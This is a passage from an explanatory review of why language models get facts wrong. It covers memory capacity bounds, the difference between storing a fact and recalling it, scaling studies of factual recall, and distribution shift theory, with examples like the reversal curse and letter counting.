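| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | About 57,000 in the example above | 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all recalled correctly | Up to 40,000 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random bits, some far more common than others | About 40 to 4 million | 0.5–1 |

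For facts stated in ordinary sentences, 2 bits per parameter is probably the best available estimate of how much a model can store with thorough training, but training on rare facts is much less thorough.

### The coverage–compression bound

*The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) shows how many random facts a model must get wrong if it has too little memory for the facts it has seen. There are N possible questions, each with K possible answers. The model sees the answers to M of these questions, keeps at most B bits, and must then answer all N.

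Memory doesn't help with a question that the model has never seen, so its guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. For the questions it has seen, the lowest possible error depends on B/M, the number of bits available per fact. The reason is again a matter of counting:

- There are K^M possible lists of correct answers, but B bits of memory can produce at most 2^B different lists of replies.
- If we tolerate errors on a fraction D of the facts, one list of replies is good enough for every correct list that differs from it in about DM places. There are roughly 2^(M[h(D) + D log₂(K − 1)]) such lists. Here h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) accounts for where the errors fall, and log₂(K − 1) for which wrong answer appears in each place.
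- The 2^B lists of replies must between them be good enough for all K^M correct lists.

Taking logarithms and dividing by M gives

B/M ≥ log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

Let δ(B/M) be the smallest D that satisfies this. The formal proof replaces the counting with the fact that B bits of memory can carry at most B bits of information about the answers. Averaging over seen and unseen questions gives the bound:

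total error ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The first term comes from facts that the model saw but stored too coarsely, and the second from facts that it never saw. (If all questions are equally likely, 1 − M/N is the missing mass.)

Suppose each question has 10 possible answers and the memory holds 160 bits. Storing an answer exactly takes 3.32 bits, so 48 facts fit without error. With 96 facts, each gets only 1.67 bits, and the formula gives an error of at least 26% on facts the model has seen. If users can ask 192 questions, half of them unseen, the total error is at least 0.5 × 26% + 0.5 × 90% = 58%.

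| Facts seen, out of 192 | Bits per fact | Least error on seen facts | Least total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3.33 | 0% | 67.5% |
| 96 | 1.67 | 26% | 58% |
| 192 | 0.83 | 47% | 47% |

As the model is trained on more facts, it recalls each of them less reliably, but its total error falls, so in theory limited memory is no reason to withhold data.

A real model is unlikely to reach these floors. The obvious way to handle 96 facts is to store 48 exactly and guess the rest, which gives an error of 45% on seen facts. Reducing the error to 26% requires encoding the whole list together, so that the replies are close to correct overall. Information theory guarantees such codes only for very long lists, and there is no evidence that ordinary training finds them.

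The bound also assumes that the model can identify which questions it has seen without using any memory. Recording which 96 of the 192 questions it saw would take about 188 bits, more than the whole memory. A model that always answers can partly avoid storing this information, because its answers to unseen questions make no difference. But a model that is supposed to answer "I don't know" to unseen questions has to distinguish them from the ones it has seen.

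### Adding facts to Qwen3

Wang and colleagues tested these ideas on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They invented entities with random names and assigned each a digit from 0 to 9. To store these facts, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen model. The adapter's rank determines how many weights it has. The table shows the error on facts in the training data. Random guessing would give an error of 90%.

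| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

As the theory predicts, the error rises with more facts, and a higher rank delays the rise. But this doesn't show that the adapters ran out of capacity. A rank-4 adapter of this kind has about 3 million trainable parameters, while 28,672 random digits contain only about 95,000 bits, or 0.03 bits per parameter.

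The results also don't fit a fixed memory limit. By the formula above, an error of 11.8% on 2,048 facts requires at least 5,000 bits, whereas an error of 70.4% on 8,192 facts requires only 1,800. If the rank-4 adapter could store 5,000 bits when trained on 2,048 facts, it had room for as many when trained on 8,192. More likely, the facts interfered with each other during training, or the training was too short. Training presented each fact only 20 times, in two wordings over ten passes.

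Rank is an even weaker guide for comparing different models. With 8,192 facts and a rank of 16, the error was 29.1% for Qwen3-32B and 38.2% for Qwen3-8B. But an adapter of the same rank has more weights in a larger model, and the training settings differed. Wang and colleagues describe rank as only a proxy for memory and don't claim a numerical match with their bound.

### Why limited memory leads to confident errors

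Guo and Li (2026) show in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* why saying "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem of limited memory. They consider a model that has seen every true statement of a certain kind and only has to tell them apart from false ones.

In the birthday example, suppose a fixed rule gives each combination of person and date one of 32 random labels. For each person, the model stores only the label of the true date, which takes 5 bits instead of the 8.5 needed for the date itself. It accepts a proposed date if its label matches the stored one. The model always accepts the true date, but each false date also has a 1/32 chance of matching, so it accepts about 11 of the 364 false dates too.

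The model's memory doesn't distinguish those 11 dates from the true one, so the model must give all 12 the same confidence. If half of the statements it evaluates are true and the other half are random false ones, 32 of every 33 that match its memory are true, and it should be 97% confident in each match. But if someone checks all 365 dates for one person, only about one in 12 matches is right.

Guo and Li score a model by its log loss on true and false statements, and assume that the facts are random and make up a tiny share of all plausible statements. They prove that the best use of limited memory is to give every true statement the same high confidence, give a fraction q of the false ones that confidence too, and give the rest zero confidence. This takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so each extra bit per fact halves the number of false statements the model accepts.

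Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that accepts the true statements also accepts these false ones. A model can reduce false acceptances by rejecting some true statements. In the birthday example, a model with 5 bits per fact could in theory accept only about one false date in 4,000 if it rejected half of the true dates. But the memory needed to accept even some true statements and no false ones grows without limit as the number of plausible statements grows.

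Guo and Li trained very small models to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters. As predicted, the models gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter. Guo and Li also used adapters to teach Qwen3.5-2B 10,000 identification numbers. The adapters stored 0.27 bits per trainable parameter at rank 2 and 0.17 at rank 4. Doubling the rank therefore increased the total information stored by only about a quarter, which is another reason not to treat rank as a measure of memory.

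In these experiments the models learned to label statements as true or false, whereas a chatbot mostly learns to write text. The theorem also takes the amount of memory for facts as given. Guo and Li point out that this amount depends on training, since facts share limited space with grammar, reasoning and everything else that lowers the loss. Some of the resulting error could therefore be training-induced.

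### What released models recall

Recall improves with both model size and repetition. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that the amount of training text a model reproduces grows roughly with the logarithm of its size and with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that a model's accuracy on questions about an entity depends strongly on how many training documents mention it, and that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size.

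Two studies from 2026 test this on many more models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and relevant. Their main analysis covers 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. The average quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly follows

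quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The researchers could not see the training data, so they used S as a proxy for how often the topic appears in it. The table shows the formula's predictions.

| Model size | Topic with 32 works | Topic with 1.2 million works |
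|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.81 |

By this formula, giving a model ten times as many parameters improves it on a topic as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on that topic. Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60%.

Larger models also recall less-cited papers. The median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. This supports the idea that small models remember mainly what appears most often in their training data, but it doesn't prove it, because the study could not vary how often a paper appeared there.

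Extrapolating the formula suggests that learning rare facts through scaling takes a very large increase in parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic, though their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Either figure is around a hundred times the size of the largest model used to fit the curve, so it is only a rough guide.

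The other study, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), uses 1,400 short questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Typical questions ask when an institution was founded, or ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy, and size explains 91% of the variation in accuracy. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict accuracy better than the number active at one time, which is consistent with the experiments on invented biographies.

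The close fit partly reflects how the test was made. Li sorted questions by the smallest of six reference models that answered them correctly, and dropped any question that a smaller model got right but a larger one missed. This favours questions whose difficulty depends on model size. It also helps explain the slope, because the trillion-parameter reference model can answer four more of the seven tiers than the 0.5-billion-parameter one, a gain of about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size.

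On many reasoning tests, newer models match older ones that are several times larger. But on these factual questions, models of the same size improved by only 1.6 percentage points a year between 2023 and 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual recall had improved as fast as reasoning, the gain would have been about 15 points a year. Better training methods seem to have done little to help models of a given size recall obscure facts.

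A model's score on factual questions is a poor measure of its exact size. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has the factual knowledge of an open model with 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimate for Claude Opus falls from 892 billion for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, probably because later versions decline to answer more often. Letting a model reason before answering also sometimes raises its score, by 17 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some wrong answers therefore involve facts that the model stored but failed to retrieve.

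### Repetition, pruning and structure

Capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but accuracy grows more slowly because each new batch of facts is rarer than the last. Suppose a model learns facts in order of how common they are, and a test draws equally from the 1,000 most common, the next 9,000, and the next 90,000. A model that stores ten times as many facts can then answer questions about only one more of these groups.

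Repetition determines how much of its capacity a model uses, and larger models need less repetition. Nguyen and colleagues found this even with random sequences, so it doesn't depend on understanding language. Models also memorized faster with practice. When all the sequences were replaced partway through training, models learned the new set faster than the first, and the largest one-layer models memorized some sequences after a single exposure. But the models also forgot the first set.

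*FictionalQA* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that too much repetition can make a model worse overall, and that removing duplicate text often improves it.

The number of facts a model stores also depends on what else is in its training data. Training text contains far more information than a model can keep. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only about 0.002 bits per training token. Training a model to predict text does not directly favor using that capacity for the facts people will ask about.

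Allen-Zhu and Li measured this competition by mixing useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Adding a marker, much like a website's name, to the start of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of 2. The model had the same number of parameters and essentially the same data, so most of the lost capacity was training-induced. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites work in which pruning the data also helped models use limited capacity better.

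Structure helps because one stored fact can answer many questions. If a model stores someone's date of birth and can subtract, it can give their age in any year. In the theory of Wang and colleagues, if each stored fact answers ten questions, the memory that held 48 facts is enough to answer 480 questions without error. In one of their experiments, a model's error on 8,192 questions was 44.7% when the answers were unrelated and 9.1% when they followed from only 820 facts.

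Structured facts can fit in a smaller model than random facts only if the model learns the structure during training. Basareh and colleagues included relations such as "sibling of", where each fact implies its reverse, and relations that combine two others, such as "grandmother of". When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, these facts needed models as large as random facts did. With more thorough tuning, smaller models were enough.

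## When a model gets a fact wrong, is the fact missing or only hard to recall?

A model can get a question wrong even though it reproduces the answer in another context. More documents or more parameters help with missing facts, but a model of the same size, trained differently on the same documents, could avoid this kind of recall failure. For facts from Wikipedia, most of the largest models' errors are recall failures. Small models lack many of these facts, and there is much less evidence about obscure facts.

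### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they cut off the article's opening just before the answer and asked the model to continue. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its founders, and stops at "along with bassist", just before the name Bobby Paterson. A second version ends with a question instead of an unfinished sentence. The model replies to each version eight times, and a fact counts as stored if more than half of the gradable replies to either version are right.

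To count as known, the fact must pass the same threshold on four questions, all asked without the passage. The answer to two of them is the bassist, and the answer to the other two is the band. In each pair, one question is worded much like the article and the other is more conversational. The researchers ran these questions with and without thinking, meaning text that a model generates before its answer. They always tested storage without thinking, so that a model could not reason its way to the missing words.

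| Model | Stored | Known without thinking | Stored, known only with thinking | Stored, not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models stored 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of all the facts despite having stored them, and GPT-5 failed to recall about 34%. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 25–33%.) In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

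The test for knowledge is stricter than the test for storage, which widens the gap between their results. A fact counts as stored after one success out of two, but as known only after four out of four. Of the facts GPT-5 had stored, 82.9% passed both questions in the article's direction and 74% passed both in the reverse direction. About 35% failed at least one of the four questions, so about 8% failed in both directions. In most of its recall failures, therefore, GPT-5 recalled the fact reliably in one direction but not the other.

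### Storage or an informed guess?

A model might complete a passage correctly without having stored the fact. The passages average about 100 words and contain clues that a good guesser could use to narrow down a year or a city. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to select answers that are hard to guess, such as the name Bobby Paterson. The smallest Gemma model completed only 14% of the passages, so the clues rarely give the answer away completely. But larger models are also better at guessing. A useful control would be to test models on passages about events after their training, where every correct completion must be a guess.

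One result suggests that the storage test can tell stored facts from missing ones. With thinking, models recovered 40–65% of the facts that the test classed as stored but that they couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts it classed as not stored. However, the facts classed as stored may have been easier to guess, which could explain the difference.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller hint, giving 16 open models the first token of the right answer and letting them continue. For English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone fixed more errors than all longer hints combined. A random first token made every model less accurate.

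However, even one token carries information. A model that has never learned where the 1900 Olympics took place might still get from "P" to "Paris". Sok and colleagues therefore took questions where the right start was not among the model's likely candidates. They compared the right start with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and had a similar probability, such as "L" for London. Either start usually changed the model's answer, but the four models tested continued the right start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

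If a model either recognizes the right start or has no preference, these figures mean it recognizes the right start in between a fifth and a third of cases. The hint uncovers some stored facts, but many of the corrected answers could still be guesses.

### Hidden knowledge

Researchers can also look for stored facts in a model's internal activity. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer gets the higher score. Two wordings of the right answer and three wrong answers make six pairs. If the right answer scores higher in five of them, the measure of knowledge is 5/6, or about 0.83.

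The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a linear probe trained on its internal values. If the probe ranks answers better than any method based on output probabilities, the model has hidden knowledge. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the methods based on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

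For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers the researchers sampled were wrong. They then added the right answer to the list by hand. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it. Sampling more answers does little to help in such cases, because the sample contains no right answer to choose.

A probe learns from about 2,000 other questions with labelled answers, while scoring answers by output probability does not use these examples. Some of the probe's advantage may come from learning what right answers usually look like. The 40% gap therefore does not directly count the facts that a model has stored but fails to express.

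### Do Wikipedia facts represent the long tail?

Rare facts on Wikipedia seem harder to recall than to store. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rarer facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the stored rarer facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

But even the facts on a little-read Wikipedia page are better documented than most of what people might ask about. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia in training data, and other websites copy it. Calderon and colleagues also dropped facts when a web search returned several answers or a request for clarification, and they warn that their results may not apply to other sources. A model can store nearly every fact in this test and still lack the facts in tests of more obscure knowledge, where accuracy depends strongly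 on model size.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied much rarer subjects. They used the OLMo 2 models, whose training corpus is public, and counted how often the names of people, places and other entities appear in that corpus. A language model then wrote four-option questions from passages that mention those entities. The table compares accuracy on these questions with accuracy on two sets of questions about events after the models' release.

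| Questions | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequently mentioned entities | 86.5% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| Entities mentioned once | 53.6% | 60.9% | 68.2% |
| Later events, from Wikipedia | 47.5% | 52.6% | 60.5% |
| Later events, from a news quiz | 24.6% | 32.0% | 41.8% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the models seem to have learned a good deal from single mentions. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, a score of 53.6% means it knows 38%, and 68.2% means it knows 58%. But the models also score well above 25% on Wikipedia questions about events they can't have read about, probably because some options are implausible or older knowledge helps. If their score on those questions is the right baseline for guessing, the same calculation gives only 12% for the smallest model and 20% for the largest. Using the news quiz score as the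 baseline would give higher figures. The question sets differ in more than exposure, so neither baseline is enough to determine how much a model learns from one mention.

Ye and colleagues argue that the facts are there but hard to express, because a linear probe gives right answers an average probability of 84% on entities mentioned once, while the smallest model answers only 54% correctly. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the first is an average probability and the second is a share of questions answered correctly. The probe also averages 81% on the Wikipedia questions about later events, which the model can't have stored, so a high probe score is weak evidence of storage.

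These results count against a common misreading of the singleton theorem, that models get singletons wrong. But they don't measure recall of singleton facts directly. The researchers counted only exact matches of an entity's name, so they may have missed mentions under another spelling. The answer to the question may also be a common name or place, and picking the right option is easier than producing the answer unaided.

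### How next-word training makes facts hard to recall

Next-word training teaches a model to predict words in the order they appear. A sentence that names a band and then its bassist trains the model to produce the bassist's name after the band's. The loss on that sentence can reach its floor without the model learning to produce the band's name after the bassist's. Failing to name the band is then a training-induced error, because the text contains the fact and a different objective could teach it in both directions.

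A model trained on a fact in one direction can fail to recall it in the other, which Berglund and colleagues called the reversal curse in 2023. They fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" and then asked who composed Abyssal Melodies. The models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. GPT-4 had the same problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

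Calderon and colleagues consider failures on reverse questions a recall problem, because these questions are no harder than direct ones when models choose from four options. For nine of their 13 models, the reverse questions were easier. But a model can use the options to answer without recalling the fact in reverse. Given four bands, it can check which one it associates with Bobby Paterson, which requires only the link from band to bassist. The multiple-choice results therefore show that the fact is stored in some form, but not that the model has a link from bassist to band.

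Wording can cause the same kind of failure as order. In a 2023 paper on extracting knowledge, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught the models to answer questions about half of them, and tested the models on the other half. When each person had one biography in one wording, the models could reproduce the biographies but answered about 10% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy rose to about 97% when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled.

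Probes suggested that models trained on a single wording tied a fact, such as a person's university, to all the sentences before it, while models trained on varied wordings tied it to the person's name. A question usually includes the name but not those sentences, so only the link to the name helps the model answer it.

Next-word training can also fail to teach a model to look ahead. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan showed this in 2024 with a simple puzzle. Several paths lead from a starting point, and the prompt lists all the connections in random order and names a goal. The model must write out the path to that goal.

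During training, the model is given the correct path so far and predicts the next point. It can predict every point after the first by looking up which connection starts at the previous one. Only the first point requires working out which path reaches the goal. Because a lookup is enough to predict all the others, the model gets very little training signal for planning and never learns to choose the first point. With five paths, it picks the right one only a fifth of the time. Models trained to write the path backwards from the goal solved the puzzle, because every step in that direction is a simple lookup.

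The prompt contains all the information needed to solve the puzzle, so the puzzle doesn't test stored facts. But as in the results of Sok and colleagues, most of the difficulty is in the first token of the answer. It isn't known whether the same mechanism causes both.

### Rewriting the training text

The gain from 10% to 97% in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment came from rewording facts that were already in the data. Active Reading, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to real documents. A model writes its own study material about each document, such as paraphrases and questions, and then trains on it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 66% on the SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, compared with about 16% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same documents.

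That test favours the method, because the researchers chose the documents that contain the answers. In a broader test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion generated tokens about Wikipedia. The model outperformed some models with hundreds of billions of parameters on factual questions. Rewriting makes each fact appear more often as well as in more forms, so the benefit isn't due to variety alone. It also takes a lot of computation and doesn't change how much the parameters can hold.

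Changing the direction of prediction is a more targeted remedy. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle with two paths, it raises accuracy from 50% to nearly 100%. For facts, Golovneva and colleagues proposed in 2024 training models on both ordinary text and the same text with the word order reversed, keeping names intact. This greatly reduced the reversal curse in their experiments, but it uses some of the training budget on reversed text.

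### Training a finished model to recall

A better prompt can recover some answers that seem lost after fine-tuning. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a base model got right and its fine-tuned version got wrong. In 77.3% of them, the automatic grader rejected the new answer only because it was in the wrong format or too long. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 answers.

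Reinforcement learning can also make correct answers more likely. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for correct short answers given without any thinking. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions, so the models could not learn the answers from training on them. Accuracy still rose by an average of about 27% relative to the original models. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 63.5% to 69.9% on TriviaQA.

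Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question. Among questions that the models initially got wrong, training fixed about 84% of those whose right answer appeared in at least 65 samples, about 52% of those where it appeared in 9 to 16, and 6–13% of those where it never appeared. With 256 samples, the original models could usually produce the answers that training made reliable. Reinforcement learning therefore seems mostly to have made the models more likely to give answers that they already gave occasionally.

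### Thinking before answering

Thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, it improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. It also reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. The Gemma models, which had no special training in thinking, benefited less. When prompted to reason step by step, they were more likely to give the right answer at least once in several attempts, but less likely to give it consistently.

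These questions need no chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why reasoning helps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with the filler and 27.9% with real reasoning. On a set of simple questions about entities, it was 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%. Using the phrase only once helped less, so the model seems to benefit from the extra computation. Adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens didn't help further.

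The content of the reasoning matters too, especially when the model gets many attempts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning but the right one after listing the earlier kings. The researchers extracted such related facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning across repeated attempts.

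The related facts can be false. On the entity questions, 71.1% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 32.2% when at least one was wrong. Much of this gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts whose facts passed a web search check raised accuracy on the SimpleQA questions from 27.9% to 31.3%.

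Training can also teach models to reason in ways that improve recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) used reinforcement learning on TriviaQA to train models to reason about their stored knowledge. Performance improved by 9.9% on TriviaQA and 4.2% on Natural Questions, but only 0.6% on SimpleQA.

Yang and colleagues likewise found no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, where their three models scored about 4–5% before and after training. Facts missing from the small models would explain this, since neither thinking nor rewards can help a model recall what it never stored. But reinforcement learning can reward a right answer only if the model sometimes produces one, so scores would also stay flat if the facts were stored but almost never recalled.

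## What errors appear when questions differ from the training data?

A model can learn a rule or a fact and still fail when questions don't resemble the text it learned from. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the questions people ask. It takes three forms:

- The question is unusual but the rules for answering it are the same, as when someone asks a model to add two 30-digit numbers.
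- The right answer has changed since training, as after an election.
- People use the model in a form that its training text rarely took, such as a long conversation in which the model wrote half of the text.

### The domain-adaptation bound

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a limit on how much a model's error can increase when it is used on data that differ from its training data. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on current users' email and then given to a new user, who gets different email but mostly agrees with the others about what counts as spam.

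The theory covers questions with two possible answers. Let ε_S(h) be the error of a predictor h on the source, meaning questions like those in training, and ε_T(h) its error on the target, meaning the questions it gets in use. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

target error ≤ source error + distance between the distributions + best joint error

The best joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single predictor in the model family can reach. The distance term depends on how often two predictors disagree. For each pair in the family, take the difference between their rate of disagreement on source questions and on target questions. The largest such difference is ½d. (With finite samples, the bound also needs a term for sampling error.)

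The proof compares h with h\*, the predictor that reaches λ:

- If h is wrong on a target question, either h\* is also wrong or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h\*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
- That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source.
- They can disagree on a source question only if one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*).

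Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h\* sum to λ.

Suppose a model judges whether proposed sums are correct. It errs on 1% of two-digit sums and 20% of three-digit sums. In training, 10% of the sums have three digits, so its source error is 2.9%. In use, half of them do, so its target error is 10.5%. If two predictors in the family disagree on every three-digit sum and no others, their disagreement rises from 10% to 50%, and ½d is 40%. One predictor could get all the sums right, so λ is zero. The bound is then 42.9%, about four times the actual error. When the distance is large, the target error can therefore be large, but it doesn't have to be.

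| Change | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|
| More training data of the same kind | Lowers the source error |
| A larger model | Lowers the source error and may lower λ, but can raise d, because a richer family has more ways to disagree |
| Training data more like the questions in use | Lowers d |
| New information in the question, such as a search result | Can lower λ |

*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound that includes separate terms for changed inputs, changed answers, and learning from a limited sample. Only the last of these depends on the number of training examples, n, and it falls as 1/√n. A hundred times more data of the same kind would cut that term to a tenth and leave the rest of the bound unchanged.

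Even a few labelled examples from the target can help. Suppose training gives weight α to the target error and 1 − α to the source error. Ben-David and colleagues show that this weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). At α = 0.9, this bound is a tenth of its value at α = 0, but a model that relies heavily on a few examples may overfit them.

Developers can also estimate the distance without knowing any right answers, by training a second classifier to tell source questions from target questions. If the best classifier of the right type does no better than chance, the estimated distance is zero. If it misclassifies 20% of each group, ½d is about 0.6. Finding the best classifier usually takes too much computation, so in practice this method gives an approximation.

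### Unusual questions and altered puzzles

In 2021, John Miller and colleagues compared the accuracy of many image classifiers on standard tests and on shifted tests, whose data differed from the training data. For a wide range of shifts, models that did better on the standard test also did better on the shifted one, and the relationship was close and regular. It was weaker for some artificial changes to images and for a set of tissue slides. Lowering error on the standard test therefore usually lowers error on the shifted test, though a gap between the two can remain.

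Language models have shown a similar gap on tasks with fixed rules. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though the cipher works the same way in both cases. A year later they found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did much better on rare versions of common tasks but was still sensitive to how likely the answer was.

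Altered puzzles look familiar but need a different answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the question of whether a pound of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead may be rare in training data and so cause errors. But that riddle is widely repeated, so a changed version is probably a better test. If a model has learned to reply "they weigh the same" whenever feathers and lead appear together, it will answer the original correctly but fail when someone asks about two pounds of feathers and one pound of lead.

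The distance in the bound measures this kind of risk. A predictor that compares the weights and one that repeats the riddle's answer agree on nearly all the training text but disagree on the altered puzzle. Training on the original riddle does little to favor the first predictor. A model of the same size could avoid the error, since a single predictor can answer both versions correctly. Removing the error requires training examples on which the two predictors give different answers.

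In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested language models on altered grade-school mathematics problems. Changing only the numbers lowered the models' accuracy. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't lowered accuracy by up to 65%. One problem asked how many kiwis someone had picked over three days and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

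A question's distance from the training data is a poor guide to how often a model will invent an answer, because models can do so less often on completely unfamiliar questions than on slightly familiar ones. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used the same templates to ask about invented artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and tended to struggle with the obscure ones, possibly because an obscure work leaves some trace in the training data, which gives a guess a chance of being right.

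### Why is letter counting hard to explain?

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The right answer is 1, but in ten attempts the model answered 2 or 3. Other assistants of the time did no better, and some answers were as high as 6 or 7.

Distribution shift is a plausible cause of letter-counting errors, because people rarely write down how many times a letter occurs in a word. But Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors more to a poor model, one that either can't represent the task well or hasn't learned to do it. They point out that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts letters reliably by spelling the word out, checking each letter and keeping a count. If R1 and the model that miscounts had similar training data, a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation.

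Tokenization causes part of the difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word DEEPSEEK as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, so it can count the letters only if it has learned how each token is spelled. Spelling the word out puts the letters into the text, where the model can process them one at a time.

R1's success doesn't rule out distribution shift, though, because writing out the steps also replaces an unusual question with familiar ones, such as how to spell a word and whether E is the same letter as D. Each of these may be common in the training data even if the original question isn't, so we would expect reasoning to help under either explanation.

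Two experiments could help show whether the errors come from the tokens or from the shift away from the training data. One would put spaces between the letters, which removes most of the token problem but leaves the question just as unusual. If that fixed most errors, the tokens would be the likelier cause. The other would train V3 on many letter-counting examples without letting it write out any steps. If that fixed most errors, the shift would be the likelier cause.

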